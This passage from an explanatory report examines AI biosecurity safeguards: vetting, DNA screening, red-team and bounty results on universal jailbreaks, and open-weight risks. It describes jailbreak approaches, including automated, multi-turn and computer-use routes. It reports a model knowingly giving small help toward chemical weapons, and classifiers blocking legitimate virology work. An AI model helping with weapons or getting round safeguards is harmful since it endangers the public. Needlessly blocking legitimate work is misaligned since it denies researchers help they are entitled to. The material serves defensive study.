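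Storing conversations is a problem for drug companies, which don't want anyone else to hold their unpublished research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a compromise in which the records stay on computers the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no stored records. The classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but a reviewer who becomes suspicious a month later would have no record of the conversation.

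Vetted access bases restrictions on who the user is rather than what they ask. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals versions of Claude with looser restrictions on biology. The company is also working with the US government on access to its Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants by August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. OpenAI released a life-sciences model called GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 and then started a programme for vetted developers who build tools against pandemics, Hindustan Times reports. Google DeepMind also vets users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI companies can build on drug companies' existing rules for handling dangerous material.

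Vetting is the best available answer to the problem of identical requests, and it restores much of the benefit lost to broad blocking. But an approved scientist can still do harm. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. One of the researchers in Anthropic's cases was also affiliated with a credible institution. Vetting may also exclude legitimate scientists if it favours large companies and famous universities over a small laboratory dealing with an outbreak in a poor country.

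### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets past all of a model's safeguards still needs materials. Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it from a sequence the customer sends. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with a list of worrying ones and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works the same way whether the customer got help from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook.

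A buyer can try to avoid screening by ordering DNA from a company that doesn't do it. Screening costs money and delays orders, so companies that screen are at a disadvantage unless the law requires every company to do it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the US government to require screening and record-keeping by companies that sell DNA and companies that make the machines for producing it. Hindustan Times reported in autumn 2026 that no such law had passed. A 2024 US government framework ties federal research money to buying from companies that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it.

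The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve before it becomes law. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for companies in 2024.

Even a universal screening law would have limits. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers from several American universities and Oxford have warned that AI could design sequences that screening software fails to recognise. Google DeepMind has demonstrated a watermark, SynthID Bio, that marks a protein as the product of an AI design tool. This could partly solve the problem, but only for tools whose makers include the watermark. Screening also has no effect on a laboratory that already has the virus, as the bird flu researchers who used Claude probably did.

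None of this makes a screening law a bad idea. Screening would be most useful against people with no laboratory or samples of their own. The AI companies' support for the law is convincing because it would burden other companies much more than theirs, though this could also be why they support it.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it called the first of its kind in the world. The government promised £100 million of public money in the announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, and Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will work with the lab on research.

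According to Hindustan Times, one of the lab's aims is to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. But the government's list of first tasks covers detecting new biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. This work would limit the damage from an outbreak, including a natural one, but it isn't a safeguard on any AI model. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* notes that the government had not yet explained much about how the lab would operate.

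The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, but up to two-thirds of its initial support comes from two companies whose models are part of the risk. Most of that support is access to the companies' own products, which costs them less than its stated value and may make the lab dependent on them. Matt Clifford, the Anthropic executive who praised the plan, was previously the prime minister's adviser on AI (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). These ties matter less for a lab that develops vaccines than they would for AISI, which judges whether the companies' models are safe and received an extra £120 million in the same announcement.

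### Several layers at once

RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop a weapon. According to Hindustan Times, RAND recommends four layers: restricting access, screening the materials a weapon needs, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. If each layer independently stopped only 70 per cent of attempts, fewer than 1 per cent would get past all four (0.3⁴ = 0.0081).

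But the layers are not independent. A lone novice is likely to struggle with several of them because he has no institution to vouch for him, asks clumsy questions and has to order everything he needs. A virologist in a state laboratory may pass them all because her credentials are real, her requests look like ordinary research and her freezer already contains the virus. Against her, four layers may be little better than one, and protection depends mostly on intelligence services, diplomacy and preparation for an outbreak. RAND's case is therefore strongest for the novices described in the companies' lower thresholds.

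### Safeguards on an open-weight model

Most of these layers disappear once someone has downloaded a model, because the developer can no longer monitor its use or take it back.

| Safeguard | Effect on a downloaded model |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training texts | Survives a good deal of retraining, but fails if the user supplies the information |
| Training to refuse | A user can remove it with a little retraining |
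| Classifiers | None, unless the user chooses to run them |
| Account review, bans and vetting | None |
| Screening DNA orders | Unchanged |
| Detecting outbreaks, vaccines and treatments | Unchanged |

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still run classifiers and review accounts, and many people will use such a service because large models need expensive hardware. But someone trying to make a biological weapon has the most reason to avoid a service that monitors its users.

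This makes filtering more important for open-weight developers than for OpenAI or Anthropic, since it is the only safeguard in the table that is both built into the model and hard to remove. But the filtering has to happen before pre-training, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability afterward would have to start again or keep the model private.

O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. If that gap still holds, an open-weight model could match Fable 5's biological ability between December 2026 and June 2027. An attacker could then use that model and avoid the classifiers and vetting programmes around Fable 5. The measures that would still work, such as disease surveillance and stockpiles, take years to build, as Anthropic points out in its policy paper. DNA screening could come sooner, since many companies already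 do it and governments mainly need to require the rest to do it.

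## How well the biological safeguards hold

Companies and governments hire red teams to attack the safeguards around AI models and find weaknesses before others do. A red team mostly looks for a universal jailbreak, one that gets a model to answer most forbidden questions. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found one for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. How worrying this is depends on how long the experts took to find each jailbreak, how many forbidden questions it got the model to answer, and whether the answers were good enough to help an attacker.

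### What a red-team result measures

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge in which participants tried to get past an early version of Claude's classifiers and make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats in about a week. Only four participants got answers to all eight questions. In its May 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic estimates that these four each worked for at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

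A jailbreak that worked on one question didn't immediately work on the rest. People who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours to get the eighth. They had a grader that scored their answers, and needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback on the sixth question. A real attacker has no grader and so may not know which answers are right.

Anthropic also compared the level of detail in the answers with that of a model without safeguards. Averaged over the eight questions, the successful jailbreaks scored about 69 per cent as high as the unguarded model. They might have scored higher if participants hadn't moved on as soon as an answer passed.

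Anthropic then tested whether a jailbroken model would help biology novices. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but none in biology, to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems.

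This evidence is encouraging but weak. A trial with eight people per group is likely to detect only very large differences, of about 1.5 standard deviations. Anthropic also warns that other jailbreaks may not weaken the answers as much. AISI's findings support this warning, since its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

A jailbreak of that quality could give a novice real help, at least with writing a procedure. In another AISI study, non-experts writing a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one if they used leading models rather than only the internet. The Boston laboratory trial showed how much can still go wrong when someone carries out a good procedure.

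### How long AISI's experts needed

AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in the first. Getting past the second's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It also warns that these times measure only whether the model complies, not whether its answers are accurate or a novice could use them.

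| System | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |

AISI doesn't name the first two systems, and they may come from different companies, so the rise from minutes to hours isn't an industry-wide trend. Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were hardly more difficult to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that protection depends mostly on how much work a company puts into it.

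The latest time in the table is for hacking, so it can't show whether biological safeguards improved in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards after the test, but that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Biological safeguards were still failing that spring. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reprinted from The New York Times, describes AISI's experts getting an unnamed chatbot to give step-by-step instructions for a biological weapon.

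Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks, even for the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate most of the work, computing costs and the chance that a company notices the attempts will matter more than an expert's time.

### Prizes for outsiders

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer prizes to outsiders who find universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten biological and chemical questions with a single prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five questions. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the prize to $50,000. These announcements include no results. OpenAI may have raised the prize because jailbreaks have become harder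 to find, or only because it wants more people to look.

Anthropic raised its top prize from $26,000 in May 2025 to $45,000 by February 2026, and an average of more than 100 people a month took part. That February, it wrote that since May it had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its classifiers. This was better than its forecast that effective ones would be available up to 10–20% of the time.

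But participants and other testers found jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. In its 2025 tests, the company could train an updated classifier in 30 to 40 minutes, and the update cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent, but some attacks evidently take longer to fix.

A bounty also can't reveal jailbreaks that people keep for themselves or sell to someone else. Anthropic considers a secret sale unlikely to help an attacker, partly because a buyer could report the jailbreak and claim the prize. That reasoning works for a jailbreak with many buyers, but not for one that a state finds and never sells.

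### Attackers can choose the weakest model

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four leading models under the same conditions. It ran 1,500 attacks on each, using publicly documented techniques, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

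| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The costs are for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools, so a real attacker would probably pay more. FAR.AI also left out the most complex attacks and doesn't claim that the two models at the bottom of the table are secure. Its results are therefore compatible with those of AISI, whose experts develop new attacks.

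The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is especially worrying because that model outscored every expert on SecureBio's virology exam. Strong safeguards on Claude offer little protection against someone who can get similar advice from Gemini. FAR.AI shared its findings with the companies before publication, so Google may have fixed some of the weaknesses.

In the same month, researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, reported getting past the biological safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*).

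That figure doesn't show uplift, because it doesn't compare people who had the answers with people using only a search engine. Digital Trends, summarising the Wall Street Journal's investigation, calls the answers "potentially dangerous", which could describe anything from a textbook explanation to a working procedure. A novice would also probably need far more than five turns of help for a months-long project. But Cisco's result still matters, because experts had already judged some of ChatGPT's answers to real users to be dangerously accurate.

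### When a model works through a screen

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out when it operates a computer by clicking and typing. In tests described in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were easier to misuse in this setting, and sometimes knowingly helped in small ways with chemical weapons development. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its usual training is "likely less effective" when the model works through a graphical interface.

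The way models are trained could explain this. If most of a model's examples of refusal are conversations, it learns to refuse after text that looks like a person asking for something harmful. When the model is operating a computer, the user may ask only for a completed spreadsheet, and the harmful part may be in the file. The model then takes many small steps, such as opening a window or filling in a cell, that look like ordinary office work. Training for these tasks also rewards finishing them, which may make the model less likely to refuse.

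"Knowingly" means that the model could recognise the danger and continue anyway. A better detector inside the model wouldn't prevent that, but a separate classifier could still block the output. Anthropic assessed the model's behaviour without its external safeguards, so the tests don't show how often such help would have reached a real user.

Later reports give little evidence of whether Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a weakness inherited from an earlier model. A useful follow-up would give each new model the same harmful tasks twice, once in conversation and once while it operates a computer through the screen, and publish both refusal rates.

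### Models that anyone can retrain

Open-weight models lose most of their safeguards once people download them. Davies estimates they are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The difference in lasting protection is probably even larger, because a company can fix a jailbreak of a closed model but not a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

The main protection that stays in the model is removing dangerous texts before training, but AISI says it is unclear how precise and effective this can be in practice.

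It is also unclear how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology. The estimate of six to twelve months that O'Brien's team cites is for general ability. The gap may be smaller for some computing tasks, since open-weight models often used a design tool successfully in RAND's tests, but those tests didn't measure practical laboratory advice. If the general estimate holds for biology, open-weight models in late 2026 are about as capable as closed ones from late 2025 to mid-2026, and therefore already better than the models the novices in Boston used.

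Strong safeguards on closed models can still give defenders more time. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can easily use it. A six-month delay is valuable mainly if governments use it to require DNA screening or prepare for outbreaks.

### Legitimate work that safeguards block

Safeguards can also fail by blocking people who are trying to prevent disease. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. In *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a researcher in Nigeria describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help designing a Lassa fever vaccine and running into safeguards. Two reports don't establish how often this happens, but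 someone working on an outbreak can't easily wait for a company to review a complaint.

Anthropic's tests may explain why virologists run into such problems. In May 2025, its classifiers blocked the question or the answer for 72.3 per cent of the items in the Virology Capabilities Test, even though the test leaves out clearly hazardous material. Fixing jailbreaks can make the problem worse. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on new attacks, the share of harmless advanced biology questions it blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

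The two kinds of error can be compared by their expected costs. If *p* is the chance that a request is dangerous, *H* the expected harm from answering a dangerous request, and *C* the cost of refusing a harmless one, refusing is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose that one request in a million is dangerous, and that answering it adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. Then *H*, the expected cost of answering a dangerous request, is $100 million, and the expected cost of answering a random request is $100. Refusing makes sense if it costs a harmless user less than about $100, as it probably does for a curious student. Refusing a CDC team during an outbreak could cost the team thousands of times more. The team is also less likely to want a weapon, although a member who did would be unusually able to make one.

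These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real chance to within a factor of ten, so companies can reasonably choose different limits. OpenAI has leaned toward answering, while Anthropic has leaned toward blocking in its strongest models.

Exempting trusted users from the classifiers reduces this conflict, but someone who stole an exempt user's login details wouldn't need a jailbreak. By February 2026, Anthropic had allowed one large life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions. A few hundred other users were also exempt, not counting government users with security clearances. Anthropic monitors for leaked credentials, and since November 2025 it has granted exemptions to individual employees instead of whole organisations.

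### Whether a breakable safeguard is worth having

Some argue that a breakable safeguard is no real barrier, because only one skilled person has to find a universal jailbreak before anyone can copy it. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Wall Street Journal that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user. An attacker can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. A company that trusts its safeguards too much might release a dangerous model it would otherwise have kept private.

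The opposing view is that safeguards are valuable even if they all eventually fail, because they slow attackers down and may expose them. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Many people with violent ideas would probably give up in that time. The jailbreak would also have to keep working throughout, and every failed attempt could draw attention. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 2 per cent chance of getting the account banned, the chance of at least one ban would be about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

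The calculation assumes that someone is looking for jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic planned to search past conversations for them using slower, more accurate classifiers, but by February 2026 it had made this a low priority because the results hadn't been useful enough to act on. Banned users can also return. Anthropic admits that an attacker might get a detailed plan in one session and need no further help, though it thinks this is less likely than sustained use.

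The second view is more convincing for a lone novice using a well-defended model. Such a person can't easily spend 50 hours finding a jailbreak, judge whether the answers are right, and start again after a ban. The view is less convincing for a trained group, or when a model with weak safeguards gives equally good advice. The safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT are still worth having, but how much they protect the public depends heavily on the least safeguarded model that is capable enough for the attacker's purpose.

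### Tests that could decide

The most useful test would be a larger version of Anthropic's 24-person trial, with current models and several jailbreaks of different quality. With about 64 people per group, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If people with jailbroken models did no better than people using the internet, breaking a safeguard would matter much less than news reports suggest. If they did as well as people with unguarded models, the safeguard's value would depend almost entirely on how hard it is to break and how quickly the company notices a break.

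Researchers could measure how hard it is for novices to find jailbreaks by asking them to try. AISI's times come from experts, and Anthropic's successful participants were also skilled. The test should record how many hours novices spend, how many give up, and how many refusals the others get. It should also let them choose among models, because a real attacker can.

Detection needs a separate test because Anthropic monitors the special access it gives bounty participants, so their attempts can't show whether it would notice an ordinary customer doing the same. An independent body could open ordinary accounts without telling the staff who review them, and have testers spend several weeks trying to get answers to a fixed set of forbidden questions. It would record how many accounts the company banned, how long each ban took, and how many answers the tester had by then. Verified biologists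 could use other accounts for normal research during the same weeks, to measure how much legitimate work the company blocked to achieve that rate of detection.
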